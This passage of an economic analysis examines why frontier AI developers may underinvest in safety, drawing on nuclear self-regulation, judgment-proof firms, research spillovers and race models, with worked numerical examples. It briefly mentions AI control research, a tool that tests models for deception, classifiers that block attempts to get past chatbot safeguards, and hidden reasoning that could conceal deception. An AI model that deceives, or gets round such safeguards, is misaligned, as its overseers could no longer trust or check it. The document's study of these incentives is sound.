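One early response was to hide problems. When the plant's owner sued the company that had built the reactor, damaging information about both began to emerge. Other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. Companies that share a reputation have reason to prevent accidents, but also to keep quiet about each other's failings.

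The operators also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades their operators and spreads good practice. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but a poor inspection can also raise an operator's insurance premiums, even if the operator has never had an accident. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, sells policies only to operators that belong to INPO and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums.

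INPO could also turn to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a plant's licence. It once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the commission. Some scholars argue that self-regulation lasted because operators always faced the threat of stricter government rules.

A 1975 change to federal law gave nuclear plant operators a financial stake in each other's safety. All of them had to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but only after it happened. They still created no effective body to police themselves until the Three Mile Island accident. American Nuclear Insurers already covered them for harm to third parties, but that did not prevent the accident.

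Trout considers the American nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation. How much of the credit belongs to INPO is hard to tell, since federal regulators were also putting pressure on the operators. Unlike AI developers, most American utilities at the time were regional monopolies, so an operator could share its safety knowledge without losing customers to the others.

### The Frontier Model Forum

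AI's closest counterpart to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 Trout thought it could be the "germ" of a body through which developers police each other, but that it had "a very long way to go" to match INPO. At the time, the Forum helped its members share safety research and good practice but did not inspect or grade them. The members also had no counterpart to NEIL that could charge a careless member more.

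Giving the Forum such powers would be difficult. Inspectors would need access to unreleased models and research that members want to keep secret from each other, and agreements between competitors, such as a joint decision to delay releases, could violate antitrust law. Trout suggests that compulsory insurance through a mutual insurer could overcome some of these obstacles.

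## Harm larger than the developer can pay for

Strangers harmed by an AI system can sue its developer, even though they have no business to take elsewhere. If courts always made the developer pay for all the harm it caused, L would equal H, and the developer would spend as much on safety as society wanted. But a court can't collect more than the developer has. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages a court could order it to pay.

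### Why the excess does not deter

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Losing a $100,000 lawsuit costs this person no more than losing a $30,000 one, so the other $70,000 of harm gives them no reason to be careful. Similarly, a power company with assets of $100 million may spend too little on safety at a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

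The power company may also build a plant it shouldn't build at all. In the running model, a developer that can lose $500 billion spends $1.6 billion on safety and has an expected loss of $1 billion, so it will release any model that earns more than $2.6 billion. With that much safety spending, the total cost to society is $21.6 billion. If the model earned the developer $10 billion and benefited nobody else, releasing it would leave society $11.6 billion worse off.

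Such a firm also has little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person in Shavell's example insured against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for damages that they could not pay themselves. Shavell shows that someone in this position who cares only about average outcomes will not buy insurance.

A developer's incentive to spend on safety also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, it pays whenever its model causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Shavell finds that negligence gives the stronger incentive, because a firm that takes enough care escapes liability. If courts required $4.6 billion of safety spending, a developer that could lose $500 billion would still choose to be negligent, because its total cost would be only $2.6 billion. One that could lose more than about $3.7 trillion would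 meet the standard, although under strict liability it might spend only $3.6 billion. For the negligence rule to work this way, courts must know the right amount of care, which nobody yet knows for frontier AI.

### Moving the cap

In the running model, the developer's best level of spending depends heavily on the most it can lose:

| Most the developer can lose | Developer's safety spending | Shortfall from the social optimum | Expected harm that remains |
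|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0 | $4.6 billion | $100 billion |
| $100 billion | 0 | $4.6 billion | $100 billion |
| $500 billion | $1.6 billion | $3.0 billion | $20 billion |
| $2 trillion | $3.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $5 billion |
| $5 trillion | $3.9 billion | $0.7 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 trillion | $4.6 billion | 0 | $1 billion |

If the developer can pay at most $20 billion for harm, the first dollar of safety spending saves society $100 but saves the developer only 20 cents, so the developer spends nothing on safety. It still spends nothing if it can pay $100 billion. Above that, each doubling of the amount it can pay adds $0.7 billion of safety spending, until it can pay for all the harm.

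Limited assets can also make precautions cheaper for a firm's owners, as the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990. Suppose a firm has a 40 percent chance of causing an accident that would bankrupt it. A dollar spent on precautions costs the owners only 60 cents on average, because 40 percent of the time they would have lost that dollar to the victims anyway. In theory, a firm with few assets could even spend more on precautions than society would want.

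This effect almost disappears for rare catastrophes. Trout notes that it weakens as accidents become less likely, and that it applies only to spending that reduces the chance of an accident, not the damage. In the running model, when the developer spends the amount on safety that is best for itself, the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 percent, so a dollar of safety spending costs it 99.8 cents. The developer also has slightly less left to lose after paying for safety. Together, these effects change the amount it is best for the developer to spend by only about $1 million.

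### Why the developer may lose even less

A developer may not have to pay even the damages it can afford. Someone who released an engineered virus might have used several AI models, as well as textbooks and help from other people. Victims would have to show that the attack could not have happened without one particular developer's model. If they had a 50% chance of failing to show this, and the developer lost nothing when they failed, its expected loss from a catastrophe would fall from $500 billion to $250 billion. It would then spend $0.9 billion on safety instead of $1.6 billion.

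Courts don't compensate every kind of harm. Damages for a death usually cover what the survivors lost, which can be much less than the life was worth to the person who died. Courts also generally reject claims from businesses that lost trade but suffered no physical damage. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Some claims are also too small to pursue. If 100 million people each lose $50, they lose $5 billion in total, but few would hire a lawyer.

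Harm that courts don't compensate may matter less in the largest catastrophes. If courts would award only $4 trillion for a $10 trillion loss, a developer with $500 billion would lose everything either way. Uncompensated harm matters more in accidents whose full damage the developer could afford to pay for. If courts compensate half the harm from a $50 billion accident, a large developer pays only $25 billion, even though it has enough assets to pay for all of it.

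The government may also help firms after a disaster. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and offered them $15 billion in cash and loan guarantees. It also created a compensation fund for victims, and those who claimed from it generally had to give up their right to sue the airlines. Firms that expect this kind of help have less reason to be careful, which Trout calls "charity hazard". If a developer expected a 50% chance that the government would save half its value, it would spend $0.3 billion less on safety.

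Large AI developers have some reason to expect a rescue. The computing commitments that Rijo reported are so large that Anthropic's collapse could badly hurt its suppliers. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, wants developers to pay for more of the harm they cause, but thinks it might sometimes be better to rescue a failing one, for example if it is close to a major safety breakthrough or if less scrupulous competitors might acquire its assets. A rescue doesn't have to protect shareholders, however. When the US government rescued General Motors in 2009, the old shareholders lost almost everything.

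### Evidence from oil wells and factories

Some of the best evidence on judgment-proof firms comes from Texas, where oil and gas drillers that went bankrupt could leave their old wells for the state to deal with. A 2001 law required every driller to obtain a bond, a kind of insurance that pays if the driller doesn't. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied how the drillers responded. Some earned less than $27,000 a year, and one earned more than $2 billion.

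Starting in March 2002, the rule applied to each firm from its next annual licence renewal. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when it would begin to apply to them. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that didn't yet.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives many of the results. The rule raised the share of firms leaving the industry by 5 or 6 percentage points, from about 10 percent. In the year it took effect, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of firms left, compared with 7 percent of the largest fifth. Output at the smaller firms fell by about 5 percent once they needed a bond. Boomhower found no similar drop at licence renewals in the three years before or after.

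The environment benefited too. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of the state's rules fell by about 23 percent. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, small drillers violated water protection rules less often, while large drillers' behaviour didn't noticeably change. Many of the drillers with the worst records left the industry, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The evidence that the rule drove firms out is stronger than the evidence that it reduced abandoned wells and violations, which relies more on comparing the years before and after the rule.

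The rule reduced the problem but didn't end it. In May 2025, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 inactive wells had no established owner because the companies responsible for them were bankrupt or no longer existed. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) describes a study of four states, including Texas, which found that large companies transfer low-value wells to smaller, less profitable ones. The study linked these transfers to greater environmental risk.

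Companies in other industries seem to have used small firms in the same way. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins examined industries that exposed workers to substances that cause cancer, often decades later. A small company that does the dangerous work has few assets for sick workers to claim. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. Their evidence is less direct than Boomhower's, because small firms may have multiplied in these industries for other reasons.

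In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling that made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. The ruling changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others, so they could compare subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with those whose parents already had it. Toxic emissions rose 5 to 9 percent more in the first group. Those subsidiaries seem to have invested less in pollution control, rather than produced more. This is close to what the running model predicts when L falls.

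These studies are good evidence that firms take less care when they can't be made to pay for the harm. How much this applies to an AI developer depends on the size of the accident. If it costs a few billion dollars, the richest developers are like the large Texas drillers, which could already pay, but if it costs $10 trillion, they are more like the small drillers. Every driller also knows its wells will eventually run dry, while a developer may believe it will never cause a catastrophe. If so, making it liable for more of the harm might change its behaviour less than the bonds changed the drillers'.

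### Trout's $20 billion test

Trout argues that developers' inability to pay for all the harm they cause ("judgment-proofness") isn't the main reason they take too little care. Trout had previously argued the opposite. The new conclusion relies on a simple test of whether each developer could pay $20 billion in damages, a figure Trout chose because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company.

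In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid. Each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Elon Musk's xAI probably could have too, because Musk had about $374 billion. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't have paid. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might have managed if investors had given it more money. Trout was unsure about OpenAI. Investors valued it at $300 billion, but it was losing billions of dollars a year, and its main assets were software and staff who could leave.

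Trout also imagines a law requiring OpenAI and xAI to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of a major accident. Trout doubts that their chief executives, Sam Altman and Musk, would act much differently, and concludes that other forces must matter more.

However, the running model also predicts little change. A developer worth $300 billion would spend only about $65 million more on safety if it had another $20 billion to lose, and about $200 million more if it had another $80 billion to lose. Altman and Musk might therefore act as before even if the main problem were that developers can't pay for all the harm they might cause.

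The $20 billion figure also limits what the test can show. Trout wanted to know which problems insurance could fix, so the figure reflects how much insurers can cover. Trout deliberately takes no position on how much harm AI could do. If insurance raised the most a developer could lose from $500 billion to $520 billion, the developer would spend about $40 million more on safety, and the rest of the $3 billion shortfall would remain. Trout is therefore probably right that insurance on this scale would do little about judgment-proofness at the largest companies.

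Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has a reason to favour insurance. But the company did not fund the research, and this conclusion weakens the best-known argument for making insurance compulsory.

### The same test in late 2026

Anthropic would now pass the $20 billion test easily. According to Mowshowitz, its October filing showed $131 billion on hand. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) said the company was selling about 97 percent of the offered shares, so most of the money went to Anthropic rather than to earlier investors. That would bring its cash to roughly $200 billion, less fees and whatever it has spent since October.

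Anthropic's market value is much higher. CBS News reported that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion when its shares reached $114.99. They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of about $1.7 trillion.

A company's market value is a better guide to its incentives than its cash, because market value includes the profits that shareholders expect in the future, and a large enough judgment would wipe those out too. But cash is the better guide to how much victims could collect, since a catastrophe would probably cause the share price to collapse, making it hard to raise money for them.

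Friedman argues that no single AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. His reference points are Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The table shows how much of each loss Anthropic could cover. The extinction figure assumes a value of $10 million for each of the world's 8 billion lives.

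| Size of the harm | Share covered by $200 billion of cash | Share covered by $1.7 trillion of market value |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (Trout's test) | All | All |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | All | All |
| $10 trillion (the running model) | 2% | 17% |
| $16 trillion (Covid-19 in the United States) | 1% | 11% |
| $80,000 trillion (human extinction) | 0.0003% | 0.002% |

Whether Anthropic is judgment-proof therefore depends on the size of the disaster. For an accident the size of Katrina, its limited assets create no gap in safety spending. For the $10 trillion catastrophe in the running model, a developer that could lose $1.7 trillion would spend $2.8 billion on safety, $1.8 billion too little. Even a company worth $3 trillion could pay for less than a third of the harm.

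Victims might not get all of Anthropic's cash either. The company has committed to spend more than four times that amount on computing. If it went bankrupt, it might already have spent much of today's cash on computing, and suppliers could claim part of what was left.

### The danger to the developers themselves

Developers would suffer in a catastrophe too. Their staff could die in an engineered pandemic, and human extinction would make a founder's money worthless. Founders may also care about keeping their companies alive for reasons other than money, a motive that Trout says the basic theory of judgment-proof firms ignores. These concerns give developers some reason to be careful, but whether they are enough depends on how developers' share of the possible loss compares with their share of the possible gain.

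Suppose that releasing a powerful model would create $1 trillion of benefits but raise the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $8 trillion, so society would be better off without the release. Now suppose the developer would capture a tenth of the benefits, or $100 billion. The company is worth $1.7 trillion, and the lives of its 10,000 staff and owners are valued at another $100 billion, so together they have $1.8 trillion to lose. Their expected loss from extinction is only $180 million, less than 0.2 percent of what they would gain.

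The chief executive's personal incentives are similar. A chief executive with a 1 percent stake in the company would gain $1 billion from the release. Even if they valued their own life at $10 billion, the extra risk of dying would be equivalent to a cost of only $1 million. The release would have to raise their risk of dying by more than 10 percentage points for that cost to exceed the gain.

Some people have helped to build frontier AI despite thinking the risk is at least this high. Friedman reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Amodei may still care about this risk, since someone who expects other companies to build the same technology anyway may think their own company adds little to the risk, or even reduces it.

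For smaller catastrophes, developers may have too much to lose from releasing an AI model. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States captured only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations. In the running model, the developer bears 5 percent of the harm. If it captured only 2 percent of the benefits, it might hold back an AI model that would do more good than harm, though it would still spend too little on the safety of the ones it did release.

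## Safety research that rivals can use for free

Innovators capture so little of the value they create partly because other firms copy what they invent. Economists call the benefit to these other firms a spillover. Spillovers make published safety research more valuable to society, but they also give each developer a reason to let somebody else pay for it.

### Why firms produce too little knowledge

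*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons to expect private firms to spend too little on research. Research is risky because nobody can predict what it will find. Other people can use the findings without paying. And a finding costs the same to produce whether one firm uses it or a thousand do.

Knowledge is also hard to sell. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Patents only partly solve this. In Arrow's example, tests show that a metal resists high heat. The discoverer might be able to charge firms that use the metal, but a second inventor who then tests similar metals also benefits from the discovery, and no patent law could keep track of every such benefit. Employees who change jobs also take knowledge with them.

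Even when a firm can charge for a finding, society would be better off if everyone got it for free, since sharing existing knowledge costs almost nothing. But then the firm would have no reward for producing it. Arrow expected underinvestment to be greatest in basic research, which is mostly used in other research. At the time, universities, governments and private individuals did most basic research.

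Richard Nelson had made a similar argument in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006), he still opposed patents on basic science, because patent holders can shut out competing researchers. But he now thought market failure alone was too simple an explanation for universities and public laboratories.

Some AI safety research is basic in this sense. Trout points to several fields only a few years old, such as mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their answers, and AI control, which looks for safe ways to use AI systems that may be untrustworthy. The non-profit Redwood Research did the founding work on AI control, as Arrow might have expected, but researchers at OpenAI did much of the early work on interpretability. Trout strongly suspects that developers do too little exploratory research of this kind. They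 have more reason to refine methods that already work in their products.

As with safety that customers pay for, the upfront cost of research is harder to justify when more firms split the market, because each firm saves only its own share of the damages. This is true even if a firm can keep its results secret.

The evidence that this happens is mixed. Trout cites a 1986 study that found firms in industries with fewer competitors invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

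### Five developers and one risk

The running model can show how much free-riding matters. Suppose five equal developers publish all their safety research, so the chance that any of them causes a catastrophe depends on their total spending, S:

p(S) = p0·e^(−kS)

The baseline risk p0 is still 1%, but it now covers all five developers together. If the catastrophe happens, each loses L = $500 billion, whoever caused it, because they share a reputation.

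A developer that spends s wants to minimize s + p(S)·L. It takes the other four developers' spending as given. As before, it stops when one more dollar saves it exactly one dollar:

k·p0·L·e^(−kS) = 1

S = ln(k·p0·L)/k = ln 5 ≈ 1.6

Together, the five developers spend $1.6 billion, the same as a single developer would spend. If they split it equally, each spends about $0.32 billion.

If the five wanted to maximise their joint profit, they would minimize S + 5·p(S)·L, because the catastrophe costs them 5L as a group. The same steps give

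S = ln(5·k·p0·L)/k = ln 25 ≈ 3.2

Total spending exactly doubles only because the number of developers and k·p0·L both happen to be 5.

| | Total safety spending ($ billion) | Chance of catastrophe | Each developer's spending plus expected loss ($ billion) | Expected harm to society ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer acts alone | 1.6 | 0.2% | 1.3 | 20 |
| The five maximise joint profit | 3.2 | 0.04% | 0.8 | 4 |
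| Social optimum | 4.6 | 0.01% | 1.0 | 1 |

Free-riding therefore accounts for $1.6 billion of the $3 billion gap in this example. The other $1.4 billion comes from harm to people outside the industry, which the developers would ignore even if they cooperated perfectly.

All five developers would gain from cooperating, but each would gain more if only the other four did. If four developers each spent their $0.64 billion share, the fifth could spend nothing on safety research and cut its total cost from $0.84 billion to $0.38 billion.

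One large developer may pay for all the safety research. Suppose one of the five developers has $1.7 trillion to lose, roughly Anthropic's value after its listing. It would want total spending of $2.8 billion and would pay all of it, because the other four have no reason to contribute once the total reaches $1.6 billion. Blomquist and colleagues discuss the same possibility for governments, where a great power might gain enough from AI safety to provide it alone, whatever other countries contribute.

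Splitting the market reduces safety spending here too. If five developers shared a market worth $500 billion, each would have only $100 billion to lose, so none of them would spend anything on safety research, even though as a group they would still want to spend $1.6 billion.

### When firms that cooperate do more research

In the example above, cooperation always raises spending, because a developer never loses anything when rivals use its research. Ordinary commercial research can help a rival win customers, so cooperation may either raise or lower spending on it. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) works out when each happens.

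Their model has two firms that do research to cut their production costs. Firm i's cost per unit is

A − x_i − β·x_j

where x_i is its own research, x_j is its rival's, and β is the fraction of the rival's research that spills over, between 0 and 1. Research costs γx²/2, so each extra unit of it costs more than the last. The market price is a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output. The firms choose their research first and then how much to produce. Working backwards, firm i produces

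[(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j]/(3b)

The rival's research affects the firm through the term (2β − 1), which is positive when β is above one half. The firm then gains more from what it learns from the rival than it loses to stronger competition. When β is below one half, the rival's research hurts the firm.

Each firm then does this much research:

x = (a − A)m/(4.5bγ − m(1 + β))

Here m is 2 − β if the firms act alone, and 1 + β if they choose their research together but still compete for customers. A larger m means more research, so cooperating firms do more research than firms acting alone when β is greater than one half.

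If bγ is 4 and β is 0.8, cooperation raises research by 61 percent. If β is instead 0.2, cooperation lowers research by 36 percent, because the firms stop trying to take each other's customers. Even with the large spillovers at β = 0.8, the cooperating firms do only about a third of the research that would be best for society, since consumers also benefit from it.

In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) add that generic, early-stage research probably spills over more than work on a specific product. Published safety methods are often this kind of research, so cooperation would probably increase spending on them. But the threshold of one half depends on how firms compete. Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2008) find that it is higher when firms compete by setting prices than by choosing how much to produce.

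### How large spillovers are in other industries

Spillovers are hard to measure because one firm's research can help other firms by giving them ideas and hurt them by taking their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by comparing which fields firms patent in, where they can learn from each other, and which industries they sell in, where they compete for customers. This was possible because some pairs of firms are close in one way but not the other.

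Research and productivity could also rise together for another reason, such as a boom in demand. To account for this, Bloom and colleagues used changes in state and federal tax breaks, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others. They found that the benefits of spillovers were much larger than the losses to competitors, and that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it.

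Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and 1,985 American firms, up from 705. They estimated that an additional dollar of research earned a return of 58 percent for society and 14 percent for the firm, a ratio of about four. In an earlier version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, they estimated that the ratio had risen from three to four.

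If an additional dollar of safety research were also worth four times as much to society as to the developer, the gap in the running model would be ln(4)/k, or $1.4 billion. There are three reasons to think the ratio for safety research is higher. The estimates measure how research affects firms' productivity and market value, so they leave out most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. They also cover all kinds of research and development at listed companies, much of which is work on specific products. And a developer that uses a rival's safety method may not take any customers from the rival. But nobody has measured the ratio for safety research, and according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there were no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

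Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, examined 800,000 scientific publications by American companies between 1980 and 2015, along with the patents that cited them. They found that companies published more research when their own patents used it and less when their rivals' patents did.

Arora and colleagues' 2020 working paper gives the example of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where Xerox made discoveries that it failed to turn into products but that Apple, Microsoft and 3Com profited from. The laser printer did help Xerox recover its investment. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that use by rivals causes companies to do less research. But the pattern is what the theory predicts, and it concerns published science, which is closer to safety research than most corporate development is.

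### How safety methods reach rivals

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Google and Meta used it for their own models.

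The method also spread as researchers changed jobs, which Arrow would have predicted. Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jan Leike, three of the 2017 paper's six authors, later worked at Anthropic. Trout notes that developers have refined the method extensively and still rely on it and on methods derived from it.

Anthropic's constitutional AI, published in December 2022, replaces some of the human feedback used in training with a model's own judgements. The model criticises and rewrites its answers according to a written list of principles, then compares different answers to provide feedback for further training. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had used the approach for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published the same month, trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. It resembles constitutional AI, but that doesn't show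 how much OpenAI learned from Anthropic.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution for its Claude models and let anyone use the text without asking. A rival that copied the text would save some drafting but would still have to work out how to train a model to follow it, which is probably the harder part.

Anthropic also gives away tools for testing models. Petri, which it released in October 2025, uses one AI model to act out scenarios with the model under test and another to score the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic tried it on 14 leading models, including competitors' models. Rivals can use Petri to test their own models, and they can also fix problems that outside researchers find with it.

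Using a rival's safety method is rarely free. In early 2025 Anthropic described constitutional classifiers, separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They blocked most attempts to get around Claude's safeguards but raised the computing cost of running the model by about 24 percent. A competitor could copy the idea for free but would have to pay a similar running cost. Spillovers therefore reduce the cost of discovering a safeguard more than the cost of using it, and companies that don't want to pay for the computing may not adopt a published method.

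### What developers publish and withhold

Developers publish a lot about safety. Many describe their test results when they release a model, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results.

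AI developers withhold more when the information could help a competitor. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. That reasoning would have helped outside researchers spot deception. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun making its researchers wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI.

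A developer can also publish a method but withhold evidence of how well it works, such as the examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. This evidence may be especially useful to other developers, because it could help them avoid approaches that have failed. But publishing it could embarrass the company or help attackers get around its safeguards.

### Why developers publish anyway

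Publishing safety research can also benefit the company that does it, which helps explain why companies publish any. Arora and colleagues collect explanations for corporate science, including that it attracts skilled researchers and builds a company's reputation with investors, customers and regulators. Companies also need their own scientists to understand and use what others discover. A developer whose method becomes standard might also gain influence over future safety rules.

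These benefits make safety research cheaper for the developer. If every dollar a developer spent on published safety research brought back 50 cents in easier recruitment and a better reputation, the five developers would spend $2.3 billion in total instead of $1.6 billion. The benefits would have to be worth 80 cents per dollar to raise the total to $3.2 billion, and 95 cents to reach the social optimum. They are probably larger for research that attracts attention, because a clever new method may impress recruits more than months of checking that an old one still works.

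Developers may also want their rivals to use their research, since an accident at a rival could hurt them. Suppose each of the five developers accounts for a fifth of the 1 percent risk. If one keeps its research secret, it can lower only its own 0.2 percent. The first dollar it spends then saves it one dollar, so it spends nothing. If it publishes and all five use the results, the first dollar saves it five dollars. A developer that fears a rival's accident therefore has a good reason to publish, although it still ignores what its research saves the other four.

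Secrecy can raise spending without making anyone safer. Suppose each developer fears only its own accidents but has $2.5 trillion to lose. If they all worked in secret, each would spend $1.6 billion, for a total of $8 billion. If they shared everything, they would spend $1.6 billion in total, and every model would be just as safe. The other $6.4 billion would have paid for duplicate research. So if total safety spending falls after developers start sharing research, safety has not necessarily declined.

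The reasons to publish safety research are weakest when it also makes models more capable. Training with human feedback made chatbots less likely to produce harmful answers, but also made them much more useful and helped turn them into a large business. Blomquist and colleagues call this "safety-capability entanglement" and warn that sharing safety advances can make it harder to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities.

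A developer that shares such research strengthens its competitors. If every dollar it spent on published research also cost it 50 cents in lost business, total spending by the five developers would fall from $1.6 billion to $1.2 billion. A developer could avoid this loss by keeping its most commercially useful methods secret, and it would still have a reason to fund them because they improve its own products.

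Publishing a safety method can harm society if rivals use it to build riskier models. If the method removed 20 percent of the risk but helped rivals advance enough to raise the remaining risk by 25 percent, the two effects would cancel out. Research that is useful only for safety, such as a test for deception, is less likely to backfire. But it also does less to improve a developer's products, so companies have less commercial reason to pay for it.

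## Competition to be first

If the first company to reach some level of AI takes most of the profit, a developer risks losing that profit to a rival with every month it spends on safety tests. Safety work then costs the developer some expected profit on top of what it spends on the work itself. Most of this extra cost isn't a loss to society, because the rival gains the profit that the developer loses.

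### Why a race produces too much speed

Allan Dafoe warned in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) that rivals who expect a large reward for winning could cut corners on safety. A firm that does this to move faster raises its own chance of winning and lowers its rivals' chances, an externality it ignores. If all the firms speed up equally, nobody's chance of winning changes, but they are all less safe.

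A small example, meant only as an illustration, shows how far this can go. Suppose n firms compete for a prize. Each puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of coming first equals its share of all the speed in the race, but a firm that comes first loses the prize in an accident with probability x. If the other firms' speeds add up to Y, a firm can expect to win this fraction of the prize:

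x(1 − x)/(x + Y)

The firm raises x until a little more speed no longer helps, which is where the derivative is zero:

(1 − 2x)(x + Y) = x(1 − x)

The firms are identical, so they all choose the same x, and Y is (n − 1)x. Substituting this and dividing by x gives

n(1 − 2x) = 1 − x

x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

| Number of firms | Share of resources in speed, and chance of losing the prize | What each firm can expect from racing (share of the prize) | What each could expect if all went slowly |
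|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| 5 | 44% | 11% | 20% |
| 10 | 47% | 5% | 10% |

Two firms would both do better if they put almost nothing into speed, but neither can rely on the other to do so. If each puts 1 percent into speed, each wins half the time. If one firm doubles its share to 2 percent while the other stays at 1 percent, it wins two-thirds of the time and adds only one percentage point of risk.

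A race can also cancel out progress in safety research. Suppose a discovery makes speed half as dangerous, so that a firm loses the prize with probability x/2. By the same calculation, two firms would each raise x from one-third to two-thirds, and the chance of losing the prize would still be one-third.

In the running model, suppose each dollar of safety spending also costs the developer c dollars in lost market position. The developer then minimizes (1 + c)s + p(s)·L, and its best level of spending is

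s = ln(k·p0·L/(1 + c))/k

If c is 1, the developer spends $0.9 billion on safety instead of $1.6 billion, and the expected harm to society doubles to $40 billion. If c is 4, which isn't an extreme value, it spends nothing. A $100 million testing programme has a c of 4 if it delays a launch long enough to lose $400 million of profit, which is only about 7 percent of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The best level of safety spending for society stays at $4.6 billion as long as the lost profit goes to a rival, but it would be somewhat lower if the delay also kept useful products from customers.

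### How the lead and the information matter

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, points out that a disaster hurts all the teams equally.

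Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The weaker team can match a leader with safety s by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. If it won that way, it could expect s − Δ. If it let the leader win, it could expect s(1 − e). It stays back as long as the second amount is at least as large, so the leader can afford a safety level of up to

s = Δ/e

With a lead of 0.3 and an e of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the teams minded losing half as much, so that e was 0.5, it would be 40 percent. If e is 1 and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third and the average chance of disaster is 67 percent. If skill ranges from 0 to 2 instead, larger leads are more common and the average chance falls to 42 percent.

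Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't tell exactly how much safety it could give up to win.

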